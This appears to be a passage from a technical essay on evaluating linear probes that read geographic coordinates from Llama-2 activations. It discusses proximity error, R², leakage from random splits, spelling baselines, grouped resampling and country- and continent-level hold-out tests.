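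Randomly assigning the predictions to names would make each name's own prediction equally likely to take any rank. The average proximity error would then be 0.5, whatever the size or shape of the pool. A single name can score worse than this, up to 1.

For the five towns in the last section, the average proximity error is 0.20 for the compressed probe and 0.10 for the probe that swapped two towns. The compressed probe is therefore worse by proximity error, as it is by R² but not by Spearman. Its predictions are bunched in the middle of the map, so the prediction for one town can fall closer to another town's true location than that town's own prediction does.

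But proximity error stops changing once a larger error no longer affects the ranking. If a probe gave all five towns the right spacing but shifted them 100 degrees north (a linear probe can predict impossible latitudes), the average proximity error would be 0.5. Shifting them by 1,000 degrees would leave it at 0.5. The metric also compares a town's prediction with the predictions for other towns, not with their true locations. If a probe moves every Siberian town into Europe, hardly any predictions remain in Siberia that could be closer to a town's true location than its own prediction is.

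A probe can achieve a low proximity error with only coarse information. Suppose it sorts names into k equal, well-separated groups but cannot order the names within a group. On average, half of the group's predictions will then be closer to a name's true value than the prediction for that name, giving a proximity error of 1/(2k). Seven such groups give 0.071, the same value that Gurnee and Tegmark report for world places with the 70-billion-parameter model on their default split, averaged by country.

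Two proximity errors from different lists cannot be compared. If predictions were evenly spread over the Earth's land, 7.1 per cent of them would fill a circle with a radius of about 1,800 km. The same model has a proximity error of 0.262 on New York places, averaged by borough. If predictions were evenly spread over the city, that share of them would fill a circle with a radius of about 8 km. Real predictions cluster, so these distances are rough, but the error on the ground is far smaller for New York, even though its proximity error is much higher.

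### What belongs in the pool

Even within one list, proximity error depends on which other names are included. The world list has an excess of British railway stations, and each station whose prediction lands near London can raise the proximity error of a London landmark. Deleting the stations from the comparison pool would lower the landmark's error without any change to the probe.

The definition in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* does not specify whether the pool contains only test names, the training names as well, or only names from the target's own country or state. The last choice would change what the error means. Suppose a country contains 1 per cent of all names, and a probe puts them in the right country but in random order. The average proximity error is 0.5 if the pool contains only that country's names, and about 0.005 if it contains names from the whole world.

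The pool was probably not limited to the target's own country. If it were, an average of 0.071 would require the probe to locate places very accurately within countries, and an R² of 0.911 on a worldwide list leaves too much error for that. The published values don't show whether the pool included training names. Gurnee and Tegmark write that all their code is available, but according to SourcePulse's *world-models by wesg52*, a third-party summary of their repository, only the datasets are there and the full experimental code has not been released. The exact pool and the treatment of ties therefore remain unconfirmed.

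Exact ties should be rare for a ridge probe on real activations, unless two entries have the same name, so the tie rule probably made little difference to the published averages. It makes a large difference to the baselines that one would want to compare them with. If a predictor puts every place at the same point, all its predictions tie. Its proximity error is 0, a perfect score, if only strictly closer predictions count, and 1 if ties count as closer. Counting each tie as half gives 0.5, which is the sensible result for a predictor with no information. If a predictor instead puts every place at the centre of its country, the error for places in a country with a tenth of the names would be about 0 if ties don't count, 0.05 if they count as half and 0.10 if they count fully, provided that no other country's centre is closer to the place's true location.

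Proximity error also depends on how it is averaged. On the world list, the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models both have a proximity error of 0.071, although R² rose from 0.881 to 0.911. This error is averaged over countries, so a country with a dozen test names counts as much as one with a thousand, and improvements concentrated in the largest countries would barely affect it. When Gurnee and Tegmark average over kinds of entity instead, excluding the most common kind, the error is 0.120 for the smaller model and 0.113 for the larger one. These figures come from the same default split.

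### Area instead of other names

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, use a metric, the hit rate at 1 per cent, that does not depend on a pool of names. They trained a model to match short descriptions from Airbnb listings, such as "five-minute walk from the beach", to locations in Los Angeles or London. They divided each city into a grid of 10,000 cells, and the model scores every cell for each description. The hit rate is the share of descriptions whose true cell is among the 100 highest-scoring cells. A fixed rule breaks ties so that the selection always has exactly 100 cells. Random scores would give a hit rate of 1 per cent.

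In London the basic model reached 55.1 per cent. Adding descriptions generated by a language model for thinly covered areas raised this to at most 56.0 per cent, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points between training runs. Based on the cell sizes Chu and colleagues give for their data split, 1 per cent of either city has about the area of a circle with a 3 km radius. For a map of the Earth's land, the radius would be nearly 700 km, so hit rates for areas of different sizes aren't comparable either.

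Unlike proximity error, the hit rate gives the same weight to a square kilometre of city centre and a square kilometre of empty hillside. Adding or removing names doesn't change the score for an existing description, as long as the edges of the map stay fixed. The high-scoring region can also have several separate parts, which suits a description that fits many places along a coast. With a world map, a model that can't tell which of the two Londons is meant could give both a high score and count as correct for either.

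A ridge probe cannot do this because it produces only one point. The natural substitute is to draw a circle around that point covering 1 per cent of the map and count how often the true place falls inside it, which is the same as measuring accuracy within a fixed radius. Chu and colleagues probed their own language models for coordinates and scored the probes by squared error.

The table shows what each metric measures and the score it gives to predictions that carry no information about the individual names.

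| Measure | Question it answers | Score without information |
|---|---|---|
| R² | How much of a constant guess's squared error does the probe remove? | About 0 |
| Spearman correlation | Do the predictions follow the right order along one coordinate? | About 0 |
| Mean kilometre error | How far off are the predictions on average, including the worst misses? | Depends on the list |
| Median kilometre error | How far off is a typical prediction? | Depends on the list |
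| Share within a fixed radius | How often is the prediction close enough for a stated purpose? | Depends on the list and radius |
| Error reduction | How much smaller is the distance error than with shuffled coordinates? | About 0 |
| Proximity error | What share of other names does the probe put closer to the true place? | 0.5 if ties count as half |
| Hit rate at 1 per cent of the area | How often is the true place in the highest-scoring 1 per cent of the map? | 1 per cent |

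## How a random split lets neighbours supply the answer

These measures compare predictions with true positions, so they don't show what information the probe used. Under a random split, the training set almost always contains labelled places from the same country as a test town, so the probe can place the town well without reading any coordinates from the town's activation.

### From a country to a coordinate

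Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. They expected Llama-2 to have a membership feature for each country, meaning a direction in the activations that indicates only whether a place is in that country. Suppose these features are perpendicular and are the only geographic information in the activations, and the test set contains a French town.

1. The network processes the town's name. In the resulting activation, the France feature is 1 and every other country's feature is 0.
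2. The training set contains 500 other French places. Their France feature is also 1, and each comes with its true latitude. These latitudes average 46.5 degrees.
3. The ridge formula sets the weight on the France feature to 500 × 46.5 / (500 + λ). With λ = 5 the weight is 46.0, and with a smaller penalty it is closer to the average.
4. The probe multiplies the test town's France feature by this weight and predicts a latitude of 46.0 degrees.

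The probe learned the latitude from the labels of other French places, since nothing in the activation indicated where France is. A random split almost guarantees that the training set contains such labels. If four-fifths of the names are in training and a test town's country has ten other names on the list, the chance that none of those ten is in training is about one in ten million.

Leakage is information about the test answers that reaches the probe through the training set and would not be available in the use the score is meant to describe. The French labels are therefore leakage if the claim is that Llama-2 contains a map, because they supplied the part that shows where France is, but not if the claim is that a probe trained on some French towns can place others.

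### The score for knowing only the country

The R² of such a probe follows from splitting the variance in two. Write y_i for the latitude of place i, ȳ for the mean of all places and ȳ_c(i) for the mean of the places in its country. Then

$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 = \sum_i (\bar y_{c(i)}-\bar y)^2 + \sum_i (y_i-\bar y_{c(i)})^2 .$$

The cross term drops out because the deviations from a country's mean sum to zero within that country. A probe that predicts ȳ_c(i) for every place has a squared error equal to the last sum, so

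$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance within countries}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{\text{variance between countries}}{\text{total variance}} .$$

In practice the probe estimates a country's centre from the training places, so its estimate differs slightly from the centre of the test places. With 100 training places in a country, this adds about 1 per cent to the expected squared error for that country.

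Suppose a one-dimensional world has four equally large countries, centred at 0, 10, 20 and 30. The places in each country are spread evenly within 3 units of its centre, so the variance within a country is 6²/12 = 3. The centres are 15, 5, 5 and 15 units from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225)/4 = 125. A probe that uses only the country has an R² of 125/128, or 0.98.

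The probe's other scores are just as good, even though it puts every place in a country on the same point. The Spearman correlation is √(1 − 1/4²), about 0.97, because the probe fails only to order places within the same country. Proximity error is 0.125 if ties count half, because a quarter of all predictions tie with the place's own and no other country's centre is nearer than 7 units.

A second probe gets every distance within each country exactly right, but places the first and third countries 2 units too high and the second and fourth 2 units too low. Its squared error is 4 for every place, so its R² is 0.969, slightly below the 0.977 of the probe with no detail within countries. The second probe does better on Spearman correlation (1.00) and proximity error (0.11), but by margins that few readers would notice in a table.

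The gaps between the countries also raise R². If each country were wide enough to touch the next, R² for the country-only probe would fall to 0.94, while its Spearman correlation and proximity error would stay the same.

Finer membership features would bring the probe closer still to a perfect score. If each of the four original countries had three equal provinces, a probe that used only the province would have an R² of 0.997 and a proximity error of 0.04. It would need labelled places in all twelve provinces, and a random split supplies them. (If a researcher removed a country from the training data, the probe would have no position for it.)

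### Countries on the real list

Barenholtz computed the between-country share for the world places and found 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. He also scored a predictor that receives each test place's true country and returns the mean coordinates of the training places there. It scored the same 0.96 and 0.97, higher than any of the published Llama-2 world probes. The comparison favours this predictor, because a probe must recover the country from the activation. Still, the result shows that a world R² of 0.91 can be reached without any information about position within a country.

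A model could realistically represent a place's country and little else about its location. *GPSBench* (2026) tested language models on associating coordinates with places. Gemini-2.5-Pro got the country right in 96.8 per cent of cases and the city in 23.0 per cent, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 59.4 and 1.0 per cent. These scores are for written answers, though, and a probe might find detail in the activations that is missing from the answers.

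To look for such detail in Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, where the country-only predictor scores 0 by construction. So the probe orders places within countries, but poorly. When he replaced every prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Part of that gain comes from moving places that the probe had put in the wrong country, so it makes the probe's ordering within countries look less useful than it is.

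He then removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the country label could predict, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² fell to 0.01 or less. A network with a perfect latitude direction would have given almost the same result, so the drop doesn't show that the activations contain only country membership. After the removal, every country has roughly the same average activation, so no linear probe can tell countries apart. Only the variance within countries is left to explain, and for latitude that is 4 per cent of the total, so even a perfect direction would score 0.04.

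The within-country correlation is much more informative here. It rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude once the country information was removed, presumably because the probe no longer had to use its weights to separate countries. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30 per cent of the within-country variance, so Llama-2-7B has a moderate amount of order inside countries. Within-country variance is only 4 per cent of the total, so this order adds only about 0.012 to R² on a worldwide list. The order could still come from features that encode which state or province a place belongs to.

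### Shared region

Countries and provinces are both examples of a shared region. The network doesn't need a clean feature for the region, as long as it processes neighbouring places similarly.

Barenholtz found that associations in text can predict much of the variation in places' coordinates. He fitted probes to Wikipedia2Vec, which assigns every Wikipedia article one fixed vector based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. These vectors reached an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates, against 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The gap in R² understates how much more precise the Llama-2 predictions were. Half of them fell within 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors.

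Nearby training points should help a probe more where places are dense. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for numerical representations of urban areas, found that random splits gave higher scores than splits into spatial blocks for most tasks and models. The inflation was largest for densely sampled targets, such as population and land surface temperature, and smaller for coarser ones, such as GDP. Models based on coordinates gained a lot from random splits on the dense targets, which suggests that they were filling in values from nearby training points. On the world list, the same effect would improve predictions for a British railway station more than for a town in Siberia.

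### Shared wording

The spelling of a test place's name can also leak information from the training labels, even if the network has no geographic knowledge. Hu and Janowicz (2018), in *An empirical study on the names of points of interest*, analysed the names of 112,071 businesses and other places in seven US metropolitan areas. To find local terms, they multiplied a word's frequency in one area by the logarithm of 7 divided by the number of areas that use it, so a word that occurs in all seven scores zero. They counted identical names within an area only once to stop chains such as Walmart from dominating.

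The top terms were most often city names, such as "scottsdale" and "charlotte". Others were state names and abbreviations, landscape words like "desert" around Phoenix and Las Vegas, and sports teams. In Madison, Wisconsin, one top term was "zimbrick", after a family of car dealers. A probe trained on a few Zimbrick dealerships and their coordinates could place another one from its name.

Gurnee and Tegmark's lists contain many such cues. The reworded world names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", still include the state or province. The US list includes ZIP codes, and codes with the same first three digits are usually in the same part of a state.

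In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Garg measured how well a name's spelling alone predicts its label. He counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name, so "Iowa" contributes "Io", "ow", "wa", "Iow", "owa" and "Iowa". He then fitted several kinds of predictor to these counts, chose the best on part of the training data, and scored it on the published test names. These predictors don't use a language model, so everything they get right comes from the labels of training names with similar spelling.

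| Dataset | Spelling alone, R² (95% interval) | 7B probe | 70B probe | Share of the remaining gap that the 70B probe closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.86 |
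| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.54 |

The last column is the probe's R² minus the spelling score, divided by 1 minus the spelling score. For New York, the 70B probe falls inside the interval for spelling and the 7B probe falls below it. Garg concludes that these scores cannot distinguish a map of the city from cues in the names. They do not rule out a map either, since a probe could read real locations from the activations and still score 0.36.

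The comparison somewhat favours spelling, because some of his predictors are nonlinear and the published probes in the table are linear. But a better way of processing the names could raise the spelling scores.

For world places, the probes use more than spelling, since they score 0.911 and spelling alone scores 0.61. But the whole gap could come from names whose country Llama-2 has learned even though the spelling gives no clue to it. Shared wording therefore can't fully explain the probes' score, but shared region still could.

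Part of the wording signal is present before the network processes the name. Barenholtz fitted probes to the input of Llama-2-7B's first layer, where the vector for a name's last token depends only on that token. The R² was 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, so the last token, often just a fragment of a word, accounts for about half of the variance in each coordinate.

### Near-duplicates and grouped splits

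Two names are near-duplicates if they refer to almost the same thing and have almost the same answer. If a test name has one near-duplicate, a random split with four-fifths of the names in training puts the near-duplicate there four times out of five. To get close to the right answer for the test name, the probe then only has to give similar activations similar answers.

Gurnee and Tegmark's grouped splits for New York complexes and for creators' works guard against such near-duplicates. Songs, films and books needed grouping because of how Gurnee and Tegmark had worded the entries. Many titles are generic, so they added the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It", and all of an author's books then began with the same words.

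Without the grouping, a probe could have predicted much of the variation in release dates from the creator's name. Suppose release dates are spread evenly over the 70 years from 1950 to 2020, which gives a standard deviation of about 20 years, and the dates of each creator's works have a standard deviation of 8 years. The variance between creators is then 84 per cent of the total, so by the derivation above, a probe that only recognised the creator would have an R² of about 0.84.

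Garg suggests that spelling does so badly on entertainment because the split groups works by creator. What a predictor learns from the spelling of one creator's name is useless when all the test works are by other people. This is plausible, but he does not report a run without the grouping, and titles and personal names may contain little information about dates from 1950 onwards. Refitting the same spelling predictors on a random split would settle the question. If the score stayed near 0.16, the grouping would not be the reason.

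The New York places are grouped too, yet spelling still reaches 0.33. Garg attributes this to useful cues, such as borough names and numbers, that occur in many complexes. Even with each complex kept together, a school with "Bronx" in its name can be in the test set while a clinic with "Bronx" in its name is in training. In Manhattan, numbered streets run in order from south to north, so even a street number that never occurs in training can help predict latitude. Again there is no ungrouped run, so the score might have been higher without grouping.

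A grouped split thus blocks only the cues that are specific to a group. It prevents a probe from inferring a test item's date from a name like "Stephen King" that it saw in training, but the training set still contains hundreds of songs from the same years as a test song by an unfamiliar artist. The entertainment probes' scores of 0.788 and 0.885 are therefore good evidence against shared wording as the explanation, but much weaker evidence on whether Llama-2 has a timeline.

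Gurnee and Tegmark also removed duplicate names from the US list, which would otherwise have had 31 Washington Counties. They kept a place with a duplicate name only if its population was at least twice that of the next largest place with the same name. This fixes the opposite problem, where one name has several different answers, which would lower a probe's score. A city and a county that share a name can still end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

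### Why the test set is smaller than it looks

A test set provides less independent evidence when it is full of neighbours. If a probe puts a country's centre too far north, it misplaces all of that country's towns in the same direction, so a hundred such towns provide little more evidence than ten.

Suppose that a test set has n places in groups of m. Let σ² be the variance of the error for each place, where "error" means whatever the score averages, such as squared error. Errors in the same group have a correlation of ρ, and errors in different groups are unrelated. The sum of the errors in one group has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

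$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

With n independent places it would be σ²/n. The test set is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent places. For 4,000 places in groups of 20 with an error correlation of 0.5, this is 4,000/10.5, or about 381. The true standard error is 3.2 times what a calculation with 4,000 independent places would give. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 4,000 places to 1,379, and with a correlation of 1 only the 200 groups count.

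The test set in Barenholtz's main comparison has 6,690 places in 273 countries, an average of about 25 per country. With the same illustrative correlation of 0.5, those places would provide about as much information as 525 independent ones. The real number would probably be lower, because countries differ greatly in size and a few large ones dominate the average.

### Resampling whole groups

Researchers can get a reliable confidence interval without knowing ρ by resampling whole countries instead of individual places. The usual bootstrap draws test places at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, computes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. Drawing places individually treats neighbours as independent, so the interval is too narrow. The country version draws countries with replacement and adds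 all of a country's test places to the sample each time that country is drawn.

Garg resampled complexes for New York and creators for entertainment, but he mentions no grouping for the other lists, so his interval for spelling on the world places, 0.59 to 0.62, is probably too narrow. Barenholtz resampled countries. On 5,984 places, he found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.11 higher in R² than the Wikipedia2Vec article vectors, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.24. That interval is more than five times as wide as Garg's, although a difference between two probes on the same places often has a narrower interval than a single score. The comparison is loose because the intervals describe different quantities, but it suggests that a worldwide score can depend heavily on a few countries.

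The choice of group matters as much for resampling as it does for the split. Resampling countries ignores the similarity between Belgium and the Netherlands, and resampling New York's five boroughs would give too few groups for a reliable interval. Barenholtz also kept the fitted probes fixed while he resampled, so his intervals leave out the variation from using a different training set. Resampling widens the interval around the score but doesn't remove any leakage. The score stays as high as before because almost every country in every resample still has labelled places in the training set.

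## Holding out countries, states and boroughs

Researchers have to remove all French labels from the training set to keep a probe from using them to locate a French town. Gurnee and Tegmark did this in turn for every country, state and borough in their three lists of places. When France is held out, the probe predicts French locations after training only on labels from other countries.

### The procedure and the 2023 results

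For the world list, the block hold-out has four steps.

1. Remove every French place from the training data.
2. Refit the ridge probe on the places in all other countries.
3. Apply the new probe to the French places and compute each one's proximity error (the share of other entities that the probe puts closer to the true position).
4. Average over the French places, repeat for every other country, and average the results over countries.

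The blocks in the US list are the lower 48 states and Washington, D.C., and those in the New York list are the five boroughs. For comparison, Gurnee and Tegmark averaged the error the same way for test places under their default split, which leaves other places from the same block in the training set.

| Blocks | Model | Default split | Block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7B | 0.071 | 0.170 |
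| | 13B | 0.068 | 0.156 |
| | 70B | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US states | 7B | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| | 13B | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| | 70B | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York boroughs | 7B | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| | 13B | 0.319 | 0.470 |
| | 70B | 0.262 | 0.433 |

With the largest model, the error more than doubled for countries and rose by about 55 per cent for states and 65 per cent for boroughs. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that performance gets worse, but call it "clearly better than random", taking random performance to be 0.5.

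The results for the US states also weaken the case that larger models have better maps. Going from the 7B to the 70B model cut the error by 16 per cent under the default split, but by only 2 per cent when the state was missing from the probe's training data. Most of the gain therefore depended on having labelled places in the same state.

The New York probes did worst. When the Bronx is held out, the word "Bronx" is useless as a cue because no training label goes with it. Garg found that spelling alone could account for the default New York scores. The held-out errors are high, as one would expect if the probes relied heavily on such cues, but they would also be high if Llama-2 contained little information about the city. Each New York figure is an average of only five numbers and has no error bar.

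Holding out a country is also a harder test for some countries than for others. Removing Luxembourg leaves Belgian, French and German towns a few kilometres away in the training data, while removing Australia leaves nothing nearby. Because many countries are small, the test is easier than it sounds for much of the world list, and an average that counts every country equally gives these small countries a lot of weight.

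### Why R² fails inside a block

It would be natural to report R² for each held-out country, but the result would be almost meaningless. Take the toy world from the last section, with four equal countries centred at 0, 10, 20 and 30 and each reaching 3 units either way. Suppose a probe gets the shape of a held-out country exactly right but puts the whole country 5 units too high. Every squared error is 25, and the variance within the country is 3, so

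$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{25}{3} = -7.3,$$

even though the Spearman correlation is 1. If the probe made the same mistake for all four countries in turn, and the researcher pooled the predictions before scoring them, the denominator would be the variance of the whole world, 128, and R² would be 1 − 25/128 = 0.80.

A probe that put every place at the exact centre of its country would have an R² of 0 inside the block. That score is far better than −7.3, and the predicted location is better too, but the probe does not distinguish between places within the country. Describing both a block's position and its internal layout therefore takes two numbers, the distance between the true and predicted centres for position and a correlation computed inside the block for layout.

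Proximity error works better here, since it gives the shifted country a score of about 0.13 if the pool contains equal numbers of places from all four countries and the probe places the other three correctly. But it still mixes the two kinds of error. Barenholtz avoids R² within single blocks for the same reason, and reports a pooled R² with a median error for each block.

### Removing a block removes part of the scale

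Because the target is position, holding out a region also removes a range of target values from the training data. Holding out the toy country at 10 leaves training places on both sides of it, so the probe has to interpolate. Holding out the country at 0 leaves 7 as the lowest training value, so the probe has to extrapolate to values between −3 and 3.

Real blocks differ in the same way. Kansas has other states on every side, but Florida and Maine are at the edges of the US list, and Staten Island is at the edge of New York in both latitude and longitude. A block can also be in the middle of the range for one coordinate and at the end of the range for the other.

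A linear probe can extrapolate well only if the relationship between activations and coordinates stays linear outside the region the probe was fitted on. If each degree of latitude changes the activations less further north, a probe fitted on countries further south will place a northern country too far south. This can happen even if the network represents places in the right order, so a failure at the edge of the map is weaker evidence that the network lacks a map than a failure in the middle.

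### What a probe without a map scores

The toy world shows that a probe with no map can do much better than randomly assigned predictions, contrary to what the comparison with 0.5 assumes.

Suppose the activations contain only a membership feature for each country, and every country has the same number of places. The probe has an unpenalised constant term and a ridge penalty small enough that it predicts the country's centre for each training place. When a researcher holds out a country, that country's feature is 0 for every training place. The feature's weight then has no effect on the training error, so the penalty sets it to 0. The probe therefore predicts its constant term for every place in the held-out country, and this equals the training mean because the countries are equally large.

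When the country at 0 is held out, the training mean is (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 20. The example uses a town in that country and a pool with equal numbers of places from all four countries.

- The predictions for the country at 10 are closer to the town than its own prediction, and make up a quarter of the pool.
- The predictions for the country at 20 and for the town's own country are all at 20, so half of the pool ties with the town.
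- The predictions for the country at 30 are further away.

Counting each tie as half gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The country at 30 has the same score by symmetry.

For the country at 10, the training mean is (0 + 20 + 30)/3 = 16.7. The other places in that country tie with the town, and these ties contribute 0.125. The predictions at 20 and 30 are always further away. Those at 0 are closer only if the town lies in the 22 per cent of the country below 8.33, so they add 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.056. The total is about 0.18, as it is for the country at 20.

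The average over the four countries is 0.34. A probe with no information about a held-out country's location would therefore look "better than random" by a wide margin, because the middle of the map is a good guess for central countries.

The exact figure depends on the layout. The tie at 20 occurs only because of the even spacing, and moving one inner country slightly would change the average to about 0.28 or 0.40. On a round, two-dimensional map with evenly spread predictions, always guessing the centre gives an average of about 0.29.

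The result also depends on which places the pool contains. If it contained only places from the held-out country, all the predictions would tie and 0.5 would be the right reference. The low errors under the default split make such a pool unlikely.

So the right reference is the score of the training mean, calculated on the same places and against the same pool. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report it. Their world error of 0.164 is well below the 0.29 of the idealised round map, which suggests that the probe used more than separate country features. But the advantage is much smaller than a comparison with 0.5 implies. When countries were held out, the 70B probe kept 78 per cent of its advantage measured from 0.5, but about 58 per cent measured from 0.29.

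For New York, it is unclear whether the probe does better or worse than a central guess. Its error of 0.433 is worse than the central guess's 0.29, but the probe explains little of the variance and probably bunches its predictions near the middle of the city, which would raise the central guess's error towards 0.5 for places near the edge. Scoring the central guess against the probe's actual predictions would show whether the probe could place a missing borough at all.

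### Right direction, wrong place

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for the held-out countries and states. They found that the probes put these regions in the correct relative position, judged by the angle between the true and predicted centres, but not the correct absolute position. Their plots also mark the mean of the training data, which suggests that the probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction from that mean but at the wrong distance. This evidence is mainly visual, since the paper gives no table of angles.

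They took this as "weak evidence" that the probes extract features the model has learned but memorise the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones. The caution is justified, because if a single linear conversion worked everywhere, the probe could learn it from other countries' labels, and removing France would make little difference. To explain the result, the conversion would have to vary from region to region, or the probe would have to be relying on something else too.

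The activations may contain both a position direction and a membership feature for each country. A ridge probe spreads its weight over all the features that help it fit the training data, so the country features account for part of each prediction. They contribute nothing for a held-out country, so the position direction moves the prediction the right way but not far enough. If so, Llama-2 has a map, and the hold-out test understates how good it is.

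But membership features can produce the same pattern without any map if some cover more than one country. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves, noting that there could be a hierarchy of features that do not follow country boundaries.

Suppose the toy countries at 0 and 10 are in a western continent, those at 20 and 30 are in an eastern one, and each continent has its own membership feature. If the country at 0 is held out, the only western country left in training is the one at 10, so its country feature and the western feature always occur together. The fitted constant is 18.6, so the country at 10 needs a shift of −8.6 to reach its centre. The penalty makes the probe divide this shift equally between the two features. A town in the held-out country has the western feature but no country feature that the probe has seen, so the probe applies only half of the shift and predicts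 14.3.

The true centre is 0 and the training mean is 20, so the prediction is in the right direction but covers less than a third of the distance. If the country at 10 is missing instead, the same calculation puts it at 7.1, again on the correct side of the training mean, 16.7. The average proximity error over the four countries is 0.25, half the supposed chance level, although every feature in the network is a yes-or-no label.

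Places in different countries can share features other than their continent, such as language or colonial history. A feature for French-speaking places would be active for towns in southern Belgium, and one for places with a Spanish colonial history would be active for most of South America. If the training set includes France, a probe can use the French-language feature to place those Belgian towns roughly correctly without any Belgian labels.

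Results from *GPSBench* give some reason to expect such a hierarchy. The language models it tested identified a place's country far more often than its city, and did fairly well on the province or state, which they got right in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents places in a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which each place is a combination of the nearest reference points at several scales. If so, the main question is whether the reference points are arranged like a map in the activations, or are unrelated directions that get their geography from the probe's labels.

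### Nested hold-outs

To stop a probe from relying on features that remain informative when a single country is held out, a researcher can hold out larger blocks. In a nested hold-out, the researcher holds out single countries, then groups of neighbouring countries, then whole continents, and compares the scores. If the toy world's whole western continent is held out, the western feature is 0 throughout the training data and is as useless as the features for the held-out countries. The probe then predicts 25, the mean of the two eastern countries, for every western town.

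The table gives the average proximity error for three kinds of network. The pool includes all four countries, and each tie counts as half.

| What the activations contain | Other places in the country in training | Country removed | Continent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country features only | 0.125 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Country and continent features | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One exact position direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

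The country hold-out separates the first two networks only slightly, but the continent hold-out clearly separates both from a network with a position direction. Each hold-out rules out only features confined to the removed block, so a larger feature, such as one for the southern hemisphere, could still help a probe on a held-out continent.

Barenholtz held out each continent in the world list in turn (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania). He fixed the layer in advance so that no held-out continent could influence the choice. For Llama-2-7B, the pooled R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under random splits of the same places. The table shows the median errors in degrees, with Word2Vec for comparison.

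| Test places | Llama-2-7B, latitude | Llama-2-7B, longitude | Word2Vec, latitude | Word2Vec, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 3 | 8 | 11 | 30 |
| Africa held out | 19.5 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 28.4 |
| Americas held out | 26.6 | 152.5 | 16.0 | 144.9 |
| Asia held out | 6.5 | 70.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Europe held out | 34.4 | 23.6 | 38.1 | 32.4 |
| Oceania held out | 54.4 | 147.8 | 59.6 | 176.1 |

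Llama-2's error is still smaller than Word2Vec's in eight of the ten comparisons, but the large advantage it has under random splits mostly disappears when whole regions are held out. A median longitude error of 152.5 degrees means the probe put a typical American place on the other side of the world.

The negative R² values look worse than they are, because 0 is the wrong reference here too. Barenholtz writes that the probes predict the held-out coordinates worse than their mean, but that mean includes the places that he had removed from training. A probe with no information about the missing continent can at best be expected to predict the mean of the others. With K equally large blocks, removing one moves the training mean away from it, and the distance from the missing block's centre to the mean grows by a factor of K/(K − 1). In the toy world with single countries removed, this gives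 a pooled R² of

$$1 - \frac{125 \times (4/3)^2 + 3}{128} = -0.76 .$$

With five equal continents and no variation within them, the score would be 1 − (5/4)² = −0.56. Variation within continents brings the score closer to 0, while unequal sizes can lower it. The Americas have 31 per cent of the places in this test, so removing them moves the mean further than removing a fifth of the places would. The longitude score of −0.64 is therefore probably close to what a probe with no map would get. The latitude score of −0.22 may be somewhat better than that, but confirming this would require the training-mean score on the real list.

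Errors are largest when the held-out continent lies at the end of a coordinate's range, as the Americas and Oceania do for longitude. Poor extrapolation would produce this pattern, but so would always predicting the training mean, which gives large errors at the edges and small ones in the middle. The pattern therefore doesn't show which of the two happened.

When larger blocks are held out, success is stronger evidence of a map, but failure is harder to interpret. If a probe trained without the Americas had put them in the right place, the result would be difficult to explain without something like a map. Its failure could mean that there is no map, that the map's scale varies from place to place, or that the probe relied on membership features because they fitted the training data so well.

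Gurnee and Tegmark report proximity error for countries, while Barenholtz reports R² and error in degrees for continents, so their results cannot be compared as two levels of one nested test. The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, and he notes that larger ones may generalise better to missing continents.

### Withholding a region from the language model

In all of these tests, Llama-2 had been trained on a great deal of text about the missing region, and only the probe was fitted without its coordinates. Holding out France therefore tests whether the network's activations for French towns follow the same rule as its activations for towns elsewhere. Removing France from the language model's own training data would instead test whether the model can infer facts about places that were not in its training text. A model could fail that second test even if it represented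 the locations of the places in its training text very accurately.

*MAPLE* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions that depend on the user's region, applies this second kind of hold-out by pretraining models with one continent's data left out. The model without America-specific data showed the smallest loss relative to the model trained on all continents, possibly because text from other continents also discusses America. If so, a region would be much harder to remove from a language model than from a probe.

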